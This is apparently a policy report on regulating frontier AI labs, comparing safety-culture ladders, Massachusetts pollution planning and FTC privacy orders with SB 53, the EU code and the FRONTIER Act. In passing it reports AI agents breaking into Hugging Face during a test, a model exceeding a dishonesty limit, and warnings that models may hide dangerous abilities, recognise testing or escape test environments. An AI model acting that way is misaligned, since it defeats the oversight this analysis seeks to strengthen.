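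Direct tests of the ladder are scarce. Goncalves Filho and Waterson's *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* (2018) reviewed 41 publications on models that rank safety cultures by stage, 28 of which drew on Westrum's types. Most were about developing a model, and only four were mainly about testing one. Eighteen reported no evidence that their model gave consistent results or measured what it was supposed to. Fourteen had made basic checks, such as asking employees whether the model resembled their workplace. Such checks are useful, but employees could recognise their workplace in a description that is unrelated to its risk of an explosion.

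Newer research has not done much better. Curti and colleagues reviewed 17 studies from 2021 to early 2024. Twelve developed a new or adapted model, but only two of those validated it, using statistical tests of whether questionnaire answers fit together as the theory predicts. Such tests do not establish that a higher score means fewer accidents. None of the 17 studies used a model to find out whether a safety programme had worked. At least one study, at an Indonesian oil and gas company, examined whether maturity was related to safety performance, but a single company is a narrow basis for a general rule.

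Bisbey et al. (2019), in *Safety culture*, report that some attempts to improve safety culture have succeeded, but call the link between culture and safety outcomes "largely inconsistent". A company where people report problems and managers act on them will plausibly have fewer disasters, but the evidence does not show that each stage of the ladder reduces risk.

### Whether companies must climb in order

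Hudson's claim that companies can't skip a stage has become practical advice. HPOG's *Safety culture*, a briefing note for industry, tells companies to aim for the next level because skipping one is difficult or impossible. But Hudson presented the claim mainly as a matter of logic, and the logic shows only that a proactive company needs procedures. A company could develop procedures and the habit of questioning them together, without first spending years following them blindly.

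This fits some of Hudson's own evidence better than his rule does. Shell found it hard to describe an existing business in a safety management system, but easy to start a new business with the system already in place. The new businesses began with procedures that older operations had taken decades to acquire. Because Shell backed them, they may also have inherited its culture.

Goncalves Filho and Waterson doubt that progress is steady, since beliefs about safety can fade or relapse within a short time. They quote Andrew Hale, a safety researcher, who wrote in 2006 that we know "little or nothing" about whether companies can climb such a ladder. Hale also asked whether it would be good enough if most companies reached the calculative stage. It might be for an industry full of careless companies, but that answer is less satisfying where one company's failure could be catastrophic.

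### Whether a company can place itself

Self-assessment is unreliable because people don't want to work for a company called pathological and can tell which answer is best. What they see also depends on their position. Research reviewed in the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* consistently finds that senior executives rate their organisation's safety culture higher than middle managers and frontline employees do.

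Averages can hide this disagreement, even when it is a survey's most important result. Several of the studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed placed an organisation on the ladder by its average questionnaire score. If 50 managers call their company generative (a score of 5) and 50 technicians call it pathological (a score of 1), the average is 3, and the company counts as calculative although nobody described it that way.

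Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a study of a Norwegian oil and gas platform in which a questionnaire and qualitative research gave very different pictures of the same culture. They also warn that companies may manipulate the results if they are used for comparisons or league tables. A lab that had to use a survey to prove its "healthy risk culture" under the EU code would have the same incentive.

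They value the conversation more than the score. If the technicians explain why they chose the lowest stage, their managers may learn about a hazard. The ladder is therefore a reasonable tool for a company that wants to improve but a poor one for a regulator that wants to rank companies.

### Where the AI labs' conduct fits

Any placement of AI labs on the ladder must be tentative, because the ladder's descriptions come from oil and gas companies, and outsiders mostly see what labs publish and what goes badly wrong, rather than how managers respond to awkward questions day to day. It is safer to place particular episodes than whole companies.

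OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack looks calculative. Staff noticed the agents' message board twice but let the test continue, and the leaders who later dealt with the crash did not know about the board. This is close to Westrum's bureaucratic type, in which people may ignore information and take responsibility only for their own department.

OpenAI's stricter rules look reactive because it wrote them after the attack became public. Any responsible company would make changes after such an incident, so this counts against OpenAI only if it does nothing more. A proactive company would also look for failures that don't resemble the last one.

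Anthropic's record is mixed. Its early rule requiring tests every three months led to frequent but less thorough testing, a fault typical of the calculative stage, until the company changed the rule. Staff learned about their own weak points from writing up the weapons safeguards, which is more like the proactive stage. Anthropic also disclosed the false police tip without a clear legal duty to do so, but only after a two-month delay.

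xAI's conduct in August 2025, when it released a coding model that exceeded its own new limit on dishonest answers, is harder to place above the lower stages. If Hudson is right about the lower stages, a law that made xAI keep to its written limits would be a real improvement, even if the company followed them grudgingly.

Westrum's types differ most visibly in how an organisation treats people who bring bad news, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers would be the most revealing episode if the facts were clear. If OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns with METR, it behaved like a pathological organisation in that case. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and if that is true, the dismissals reveal much less about its safety culture.

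## Pollution plans and privacy programmes that firms write themselves

Since 1989, Massachusetts has required factories to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals, but it does not require them to carry out the plans. American regulators have also ordered technology companies to run privacy programmes, but let the companies decide most of what goes into them. These rules resemble the AI laws more than reactor licensing does, because each firm writes its own plan.

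### A law that stopped at planning

Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act to Woburn, where many residents blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the late 1980s a campaign group, MassPIRG, looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated to avoid that, and the two sides agreed on mandatory planning instead. The state's main business association backed the act, according to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

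In Massachusetts, a company that uses large quantities of listed chemicals must track each one through its factory, look for ways to use less, and write a plan. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 11* required the state's environmental department to specify by January 1991 what an acceptable plan must contain, and it set a July 1994 deadline for the first plans. A state-authorised planner must certify that each plan meets the criteria, a step that SB 53 does not require.

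The Massachusetts Legislature's *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 21I § 13* also set a statewide goal of halving industry's toxic byproducts between 1987 and 1997, but it gave no individual factory a target. MassDEP, the state's environmental department, says companies can get free, confidential help on site.

Suppose a factory cleans metal parts in an open tank of solvent. While tracing the solvent for its pollution plan, staff discover that a third of it evaporates. A lid costs $2,000 and saves $10,000 of solvent a year, so the company buys one. Staff also find that a water-based cleaner would replace the solvent entirely, but it needs a $400,000 machine. The company includes that idea in the plan but probably doesn't act on it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the lid is a case where the government only has to enforce planning.

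### How far toxic releases fell

Fourteen states had adopted planning laws of this kind by the 1990s. The other states served as a comparison group, which researchers lacked for nuclear plants and large airlines. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared the two groups using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

Plants across the country were cutting their releases at the time, partly because the federal government had begun to publish each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. To isolate the effect of the planning laws, Bennear compared the change in releases at plants in states with those laws to the change at similar plants elsewhere. If plants in planning states had gone from 100,000 pounds a year to 60,000, while similar plants elsewhere had gone from 100,000 to 75,000 (invented figures), the estimated effect of the laws would be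 15,000 pounds rather than the full 40,000.

Plants under planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that an earlier version of the study put the difference in reductions at nearly 60,000 pounds. Coglianese has since summarised the published result as a reduction of about 30% that faded after roughly six years.

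This is probably the best evidence anywhere that a duty to plan can change what firms do, and it is more striking because the plans did not bind anyone. But the effect faded, perhaps because the factories bought their lids in the first few years and had only the expensive machines left to buy. Some experts at the conference where Bennear presented the early results had expected the effect to grow, because information from a plan takes time to reach the people who design new products. They also thought that the largest improvements usually need big investments, which planning alone would seldom persuade a firm to make.

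Another explanation is that factories in other states caught up. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that ideas for preventing pollution spread between states, mainly within an industry and much less between neighbours. If competitors in Ohio copied the lid a Massachusetts plant had put on its tanks, the gap between the two states would shrink even though the law was now doing more good.

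Bui and Kapon found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut the average factory's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. This supports Bennear's result only loosely, because they studied a broader set of measures, including technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and fines for not reporting. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that stricter rules did not already cover, probably because a firm that must install a particular filter has less to gain from advice.

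States that passed planning laws may also have differed from the rest in ways that affect pollution. Massachusetts had an organised environmental movement that had nearly won a ban, and a factory owner there might have cut pollution for fear of what legislators would pass next. In that case, the plans would have worked because of the threat of harsher rules.

### When polluters report their own releases

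All these results rely on figures that the factories reported themselves, and factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them. If they all underestimate by the same proportion, Bennear's comparison still gives roughly the right percentage. But it can mislead if a planning law changes how factories make their estimates. A plant that has just traced where its solvent goes may discover releases it had never reported, which would make the law look less effective than it is. Its staff may also learn which method of estimation gives the lowest number, which would have the opposite effect.

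A plant also has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. If its use drops just below the threshold, its remaining releases no longer appear in the data. In a 2008 paper, *What Do We Really Know?*, Bennear estimated that this could account for as much as 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. The plants had not necessarily cheated, since the law was meant to reduce chemical use.

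Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and non-reporting fines changed factories' releases of a chemical only if regulators could easily monitor it. An earlier working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Bui and Kapon also found that the federal inventory marked only two of 17 priority chemicals as regulated under the Clean Air Act, when it should have marked all 17. Because chemicals under that act make up about half of all reported releases by weight, researchers who relied on those labels could have attributed the effects of an ordinary pollution rule to voluntary programmes.

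Other planning rules have had some success. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt the kind of hazard plans that American meat plants use. But they add that good results are never guaranteed.

Studies of environmental management systems, which resemble the safety management systems that airlines use, are also mixed. Coglianese and Nash think most of the evidence links these systems with better environmental performance. However, British sites with such a system kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites without one, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions, which is close to compliance without safety. At Louisiana-Pacific, an American timber company, a new system helped one plant find a way to recycle wood chips. The company had introduced the system after the government sued it over unlawful air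 pollution, so it is hard to tell whether the system or the lawsuit led to the improvement.

### Privacy officers with real influence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator, relies largely on an old law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The law does not define what those terms mean for personal data, so the FTC has developed its position case by case.

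Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley scholars, studied how companies responded. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. They extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain for a book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). In the early 1990s, another researcher had found that American companies mostly neglected privacy until an outside threat forced them to act. Bamberger and Mulligan instead found senior privacy officers who had access to top executives and a say in how products worked.

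The officers they interviewed said that the vagueness of the law helped them. With a fixed list of rules, an executive could have asked whether the company complied, heard "yes", and moved on. Because the FTC kept bringing new kinds of case, somebody had to predict what the regulator and the public would object to next, which a lawyer with a checklist could not do. State laws that made companies tell customers about stolen data also helped, because officers found it easier to ask for a bigger budget after a competitor's breach made headlines.

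In Europe, the two researchers found the most similar pattern in Germany, where the law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer with some independence. Privacy staff in France, Spain and Britain more often had a narrower job, such as making sure the company met particular legal requirements. This comparison is only suggestive, because the countries also differ in their courts, unions and attitudes to privacy.

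### Privacy duties turned into forms

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed people in less senior roles: engineers and others who build technology products, and lawyers who draft privacy notices. Privacy played little part in much of the design work they described. Engineers often understood privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or encrypting their data, and the privacy officer's ambitions had not reached them.

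For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman studied the privacy compliance industry by interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives at software vendors, watching product demonstrations and reading the vendors' literature. Many vendors promised to help customers comply with new laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with software that could produce records, risk assessments and maps of where a company kept its data. Vendors decided which questions to include in a form, and customers could then treat completing the form as the legal duty itself. Waldman explained this with Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance and extended the argument in a 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*.

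A privacy assessment of a new product shows the difference. Suppose a team wants to add a feature that recommends nearby restaurants (another invented example). At a company like those Bamberger and Mulligan described, the privacy officer joins an early meeting and asks why the feature needs a user's exact location when the neighbourhood would do, and the team changes the design. At a company like those Waldman described, an engineer opens a form the week before launch, selects "location" from a menu and types "to improve the service". The software then marks the assessment as complete. The second company's assessment may well be the neater of the two, and both companies can show a regulator that they finished one.

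### Whether both accounts can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan started with respected privacy officers, who probably worked at better companies than average and had reason to think their jobs mattered. Waldman spoke to many of the people those officers were supposed to influence. A privacy officer can have the chief executive's attention while the company's engineers have never met the officer. Surveys of safety culture show a similar gap between executives and frontline staff.

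Bamberger and Mulligan also began their work earlier, before the market for compliance software had grown so large. A job that needs judgement when a law is new may become routine once consultants have learned what usually satisfies the regulator. Neither study used a random sample of companies, so we can't tell from them which kind of company is more common. Neither measured whether people's data ended up safer.

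Bamberger and Mulligan think vague laws gave privacy officers influence, whereas Edelman and Waldman think they let companies decide what compliance means. The effect of a vague law seems to depend on the regulator. A vague duty keeps a company alert if somebody outside regularly challenges its interpretation. Otherwise, the company's own interpretation becomes the standard. The FTC brought new cases, but in 2019 it told Congress that only about 40 of its staff worked full time on privacy and data security for the whole American economy.

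Vague wording can also prevent regulators from enforcing a requirement. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonable" data security programme. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce because it did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. The FTC has since written more specific orders. A state that tried to enforce a lab's promise of "appropriate" safeguards could face a similar problem.

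### The assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

Facebook had almost everything that Bamberger and Mulligan would recommend. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving its users, for example by making public some information they had set as private and by giving apps access to more data than the apps needed. Facebook settled and appointed two chief privacy officers, one for policy and one for products. The FTC issued its final order in August 2012.

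The order required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" with named employees in charge. Facebook had to identify risks to users' privacy, design controls for them and test those controls. An independent professional had to assess the programme after six months and every two years after that, for 20 years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. Facebook paid the assessor and chose them subject to the FTC's approval. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only on request.

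PwC, one of the Big Four audit firms, assessed the controls and found them effective in its first report and in its reports for the two-year periods ending in February 2015 and February 2017.

In 2014, during the earlier of those two periods, an academic named Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook at the time let apps collect data on users' friends too, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *The Guardian* reported on the arrangement in December 2015, during the next assessment period. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted but did not tell the affected users until the story became a scandal in March 2018.

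PwC could have checked everything on its list and still missed this. Facebook's rules prohibited developers from selling or passing on users' data, and an assessor could confirm that developers had to accept the rules. But Kogan's quiz collected the friends' data through a feature that Facebook had built and offered to developers. The weakness was in the design of the controls, but testing whether controls operate mostly finds where staff failed to follow them. An assessor can read every page, which the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do, and still accept the company's view of the risks.

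The order was partly to blame. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray pointed out that the FTC required assessments, which are less demanding than audits, and that assessors could base their conclusions largely on what managers told them. But the order also required PwC to explain why Facebook's controls were suitable. An assessor who took that requirement seriously might have asked how Facebook knew what thousands of outside developers did with the data.

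In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had done little to screen those developers before giving them data. It also alleged that Facebook had relied mainly on punishing violations it later learned of, and that the punishment sometimes depended on how much money the developer brought in. If that is right, Facebook's privacy programme had not changed the decisions that mattered most to its business.

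### What the 2019 order changed

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and to accept a much more detailed order. A court approved the agreement in April 2020.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's evidence | Could come largely from managers' statements | Must come mainly from the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
| Control over the assessor | Facebook chose, with FTC approval | FTC can also remove the assessor, who reports to an independent committee of the board |
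| New products | General duty to address privacy risks | Written privacy review before every new or changed product |
| Personal responsibility | Named employees ran the programme | Chief executive and compliance officers certify compliance, with personal penalties for false statements |
| Incidents | No separate reporting duty | Report to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days if an incident affects 500 or more users |

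The rule on evidence is probably the most important change, because an assessor who tests independently can contradict the company. The personal certificates resemble those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The duty to review every product may or may not help. It requires each team to consider privacy before launch, but a company that constantly changes its products will need thousands of reviews, and people doing that many tend to treat them as form-filling.

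The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it did not change Facebook's business model. Facebook still earned its money by collecting personal data for advertising, and it could decide how much to collect as long as it documented the decision. This is a serious objection to any rule about planning. In Massachusetts, a factory that used less solvent saved money, but Facebook would usually lose money by collecting less data.

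The new assessments have at least been more critical than PwC's, which had not reported weaknesses that the FTC could act on before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In May 2023 the FTC said that the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The FTC cited these findings when it proposed tighter restrictions, including a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called the proposal a political stunt.

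## What the cases share and how AI labs differ

Oil companies, factories, airlines and Facebook all wrote safety or privacy plans under legal pressure, but only some of the plans changed what the companies did. Six features of each scheme could explain the difference.

| Case | Who writes the standard | Can outsiders measure results? | Who checks, and who pays | Penalty relative to revenue | Protection for staff who speak up | Technical knowledge |
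|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial controls | Companies design controls; a regulator sets audit standards | Partly, from later corrections | Auditor, paid by the company and inspected by the regulator | No fixed share; lawsuits and a lower share price | Legal protection | Mature |
| US nuclear plants | NRC; INPO adds its own | Small failures only | NRC and INPO, both paid mainly by industry | A shutdown stops the plant's revenue | Legal protection | Decades of failure data |
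| US airlines | FAA sets the parts; airlines choose controls | Incidents only; crashes are too rare | FAA, with public money | Losing the right to fly stops revenue | Confidential reports, usually without punishment | Mature |
| British offshore drilling | Companies, under a duty to keep reducing risk | Leaks only | HSE, which charges companies | No revenue without an accepted safety case | Elected representatives can alert HSE | Mature |
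| US offshore drilling since 2010 | Industry standard made compulsory | Leaks only | Auditor, paid by the company | Small daily fines | Workers can stop a job; managers restart it | Mature |
| Massachusetts pollution plans | State sets the contents; factories write plans | Yes, from factories' own estimates | Authorised planner, paid by the factory | None for ignoring the plan | No visible role | Mature |
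| Facebook's privacy programme | Facebook, within an FTC order | Hardly | Assessor, paid by Facebook | About 9% of a year's revenue in 2019 | No visible role | Still developing |
| AI labs under SB 53 | Labs | Hardly | No regular checker | At most 0.2% per violation | Only for reports to certain people | Young |
| AI labs under the EU code | Outside experts set the method; labs set the limits | Hardly | AI Office, with public money, plus outside evaluators | Up to 3% | Labs promise not to retaliate | Young |

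### What separates the better results from the worse

Whether the company or the regulator writes the standard explains little about how well it works. British oil companies wrote their own safety cases and improved their platforms, while BP submitted a spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that covered walruses, which don't live there. The NRC wrote detailed rules itself and still missed the corrosion hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse. Mature knowledge did not guarantee a good result either, since the NRC had known for more than 20 years that boric acid could corrode reactor parts.

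The cases differ most clearly in whether somebody competent examined the work itself and could make the company respond. HSE's specialists did both with the first British safety cases, whereas some American offshore auditors only completed a checklist. The Nimrod's independent adviser and Facebook's assessor, PwC, approved work that had serious flaws.

Who pays the auditor seems to matter less than how closely a regulator examines the auditor's work. Companies paid the auditors who became stricter about financial controls after 2010, just as Facebook paid PwC. But PCAOB inspectors checked the financial auditors' work, while no regulator seems to have examined PwC's work for Facebook as closely.

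Large penalties are not always necessary. Massachusetts factories cut their toxic releases even though nobody could punish them for ignoring their plans, probably because some of the changes saved money. Precautions against catastrophic AI risk mostly cost money, so fines should matter more for labs. Protecting staff who speak up probably helps reveal problems that were never written down, but its effect can't be isolated in any of the cases.

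Seven older schemes can't show which feature matters most. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so several explanations will fit seven cases equally well. Many of the cases are also famous because something went wrong. Comparisons within one industry, such as DeFond and Lennox's study of audit firms and Bennear's of factories, deserve more weight. Those two studies support outside inspection and mandatory planning, but little else in the table.

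### What the maximum fines would cost a lab

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation for every large developer, while the EU's cap rises with turnover. The figures below compare a developer at SB 53's revenue threshold with one that earns $20 billion a year, a level Anthropic was reportedly approaching when Gallagher criticised the size of the fine in 2026.

| | $500 million in revenue | $20 billion in revenue |
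|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| Time the developer needs to earn that | 17.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 3% of turnover in the EU | $15 million | $600 million |
| Time the developer needs to earn that | 11 days | 11 days |

For the smaller developer, the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million applies if it is worth more than $15 million.

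Suppose that each developer could skip a safety test to avoid a delay that would cost it 0.25% of its yearly revenue (an invented figure). The smaller developer would save $1.25 million and the larger one $50 million. Even if California were certain to impose its maximum fine for one violation, the fine would equal 80% of the smaller developer's saving but only 2% of the larger one's. In the EU, the 3% fine would be 12 times the saving for either developer.

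California could fine the larger developer for several violations, but it would have to prove 50 violations to take back the $50 million. The Midas Project alleged three against OpenAI. SB 53's fines therefore work best against companies that are barely large enough for the law to cover, and those companies probably aren't building the most dangerous models.

### How AI labs differ from older industries

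Unlike reactor operators, AI labs have no accepted estimates of how likely an accident is. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says researchers have not agreed on how to test for dangerous cyber or biological abilities. An auditor can easily check that a lab ran its test, but will find it much harder to judge whether a good result means the model is safe.

Tests of AI models also go out of date quickly. A pressure test that worked on a pipe in 1990 still works today, but an AI test can become too easy within months, or the model may recognise that it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues warn that a model might hide dangerous abilities or get around restrictions, a problem that inspectors of pipes and aircraft never had. They also note that older industries improved safety by learning from accidents, which may not be an option for AI.

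Competition makes it harder for labs to share bad news. When nuclear companies founded INPO, most were regulated utilities with little reason to compete, and they could lend each other engineers as inspectors. A lab is unlikely to let a rival's engineers study its newest model. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that held back returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later told TIME that his company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

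Few people outside the labs have the skills and access to check their work. Much of the danger from AI also arises before release, whereas an unfinished reactor cannot melt down. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and labs often use their most capable models internally before selling them. A safety report published at release comes too late to address these risks.

Some differences make AI labs easier to oversee. Only about five companies work at the frontier, so a regulator could know each of them well. An evaluator can also run a model thousands of times under different conditions, whereas HSE could not start a fire on an oil platform to test its safety.

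### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has defended SB 53 for leaving standards to developers. According to Gallagher's summary, he argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. The precedents partly support him. The Kemeny Commission found that people in the nuclear industry equated detailed rules with safety, and British oil companies had to think harder about their risks once they wrote their own safety cases. But HSE could reject those safety cases, while SB 53 lets labs set their own standards without giving a regulator the power to reject them.

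Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think labs should write them either. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit, writes the rules under the SEC's supervision. A similar body for AI could set the same thresholds for every lab, which would relieve some of the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic.

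The comparison is imperfect because accountants largely agree on how to record a sale, while AI researchers don't agree on how to measure loss of control. Outside standards can also be poor, as were the PCAOB's first standard for auditing controls and the NRC's training rules before Three Mile Island. A standards body would probably do better to start by setting what every framework must specify, such as the safeguard each threshold triggers, and leave the choice of tests open for longer.

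### Audits and licensed private regulators

Other reformers focus on outside checks of labs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), for example, is developing ways to audit them independently. Illinois already requires an outside check, while California and New York dropped that requirement before their laws were final, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Audits would help detect decoupling, and the record of financial controls suggests that audits can work if somebody inspects the auditors. But auditors would also need to judge whether a lab's precautions are good enough, because a lab can easily comply with a vague framework.

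Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, also favours a competitive market of verifiers, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Private bodies could pay enough to attract experts, as INPO did, and update their tests faster than a government agency.

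But INPO did not compete for members, and an insurer and the NRC backed it. If labs can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Anthropic calls this risk "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones to labs at random. Random assignment seems a strong remedy because evaluators could not get more work by being lenient.

Outcomes are harder to define for AI. A government can limit pollution and measure it, but it cannot observe a small fall in the chance of a catastrophe. It would therefore have to judge the private regulators by their methods, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped to delegate.

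Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must provide independent checks at first because there is no private market for them yet. A public body could plausibly do this because there are so few labs. HSE is an encouraging precedent, but the Minerals Management Service approved BP's spill plan without enough experts to judge it. An AI regulator could have the same problem because AI experts are expensive to hire.

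### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Congress propose

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal law in June 2026. The House of Representatives has a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and three senators have been negotiating another.

| Proposal | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | Fines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluator publishes a review of the lab's risk report | Yes, with several options for limiting it | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations | Override only if federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
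| OpenAI | Federal tests before release; outside audits | No | Liability for severe harm, with details left open | Adopt their main duties, then override them |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest labs | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Override on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Senate draft, September | Still in dispute | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Not public | Override |

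Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Anthropic wants labs to publish a risk report at least every six months and to give an independent evaluator access to the unredacted version and to their most capable models. The evaluator could publicly disagree with the lab's conclusions, whereas PwC's reports on Facebook left little opportunity for such disagreement. To prevent overreach, Congress could let the agency act only on listed violations or only through a court.

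Anthropic's proposal is weaker on incident reporting. It would require a report on loss of control only if someone was hurt. SB 53 has the same condition, which kept it from covering the Hugging Face attack a month after the proposal.

OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. An agency too overworked to meet its deadlines would therefore have little influence.

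### How the FRONTIER Act compares with the precedents

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so labs could no longer decide entirely for themselves what the frameworks contain. Labs that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over that period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

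The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, reflects several lessons from older industries. A lab would pay the verifier that audits it but could not make the payment depend on the result. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give verifiers a reason to report problems, whereas companies that admitted weak financial controls were more likely to face lawsuits. Later regulations would largely determine whether anyone inspects the verifiers' work as closely as the PCAOB inspected auditors' work.

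The bill's definition of acceptable risk is less demanding than the one in Britain's offshore rules. Under the bill, a lab's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A lab that expected its model to speed up medical research could claim enormous benefits and pass without a cheap extra precaution that the British rules would probably require.

The fines would add up faster than California's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. That is only 0.15% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, and the violation would have to last 600 days for the fine to match the EU's maximum. A lab that defied an emergency order could face fines of $10 million a day and criminal charges.

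The bill would require labs to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy writes in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the requirement seems to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. But he objects that the bill gives the government no power to investigate reports. American aviation, by contrast, has a separate crash investigator that can demand evidence. The lack of such a power could matter a good deal, because California and the European Commission both found the first information they received from OpenAI insufficient.

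Parshall also criticises the sponsors for dropping whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. The government could then invite a lab's employees to report an incident without protecting them from dismissal. Boeing's staff hesitated to use the company's reporting portal for much the same reason.

### When federal law should replace state law

In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws. Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal safety framework requirements to replace them. A June executive order created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS.

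That month, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws for three years. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing the override and strengthening federal powers.

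The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, but its sponsors still intend it to displace SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. AVERI wants those laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. That seems sensible, because labs would not have to publish a framework under the new law until at least a year after enactment, and verifiers would start even later. Parshall adds that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, the override might survive, leaving no state or federal rules in their place.

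Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a draft bill that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the senators had published no text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither bill. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
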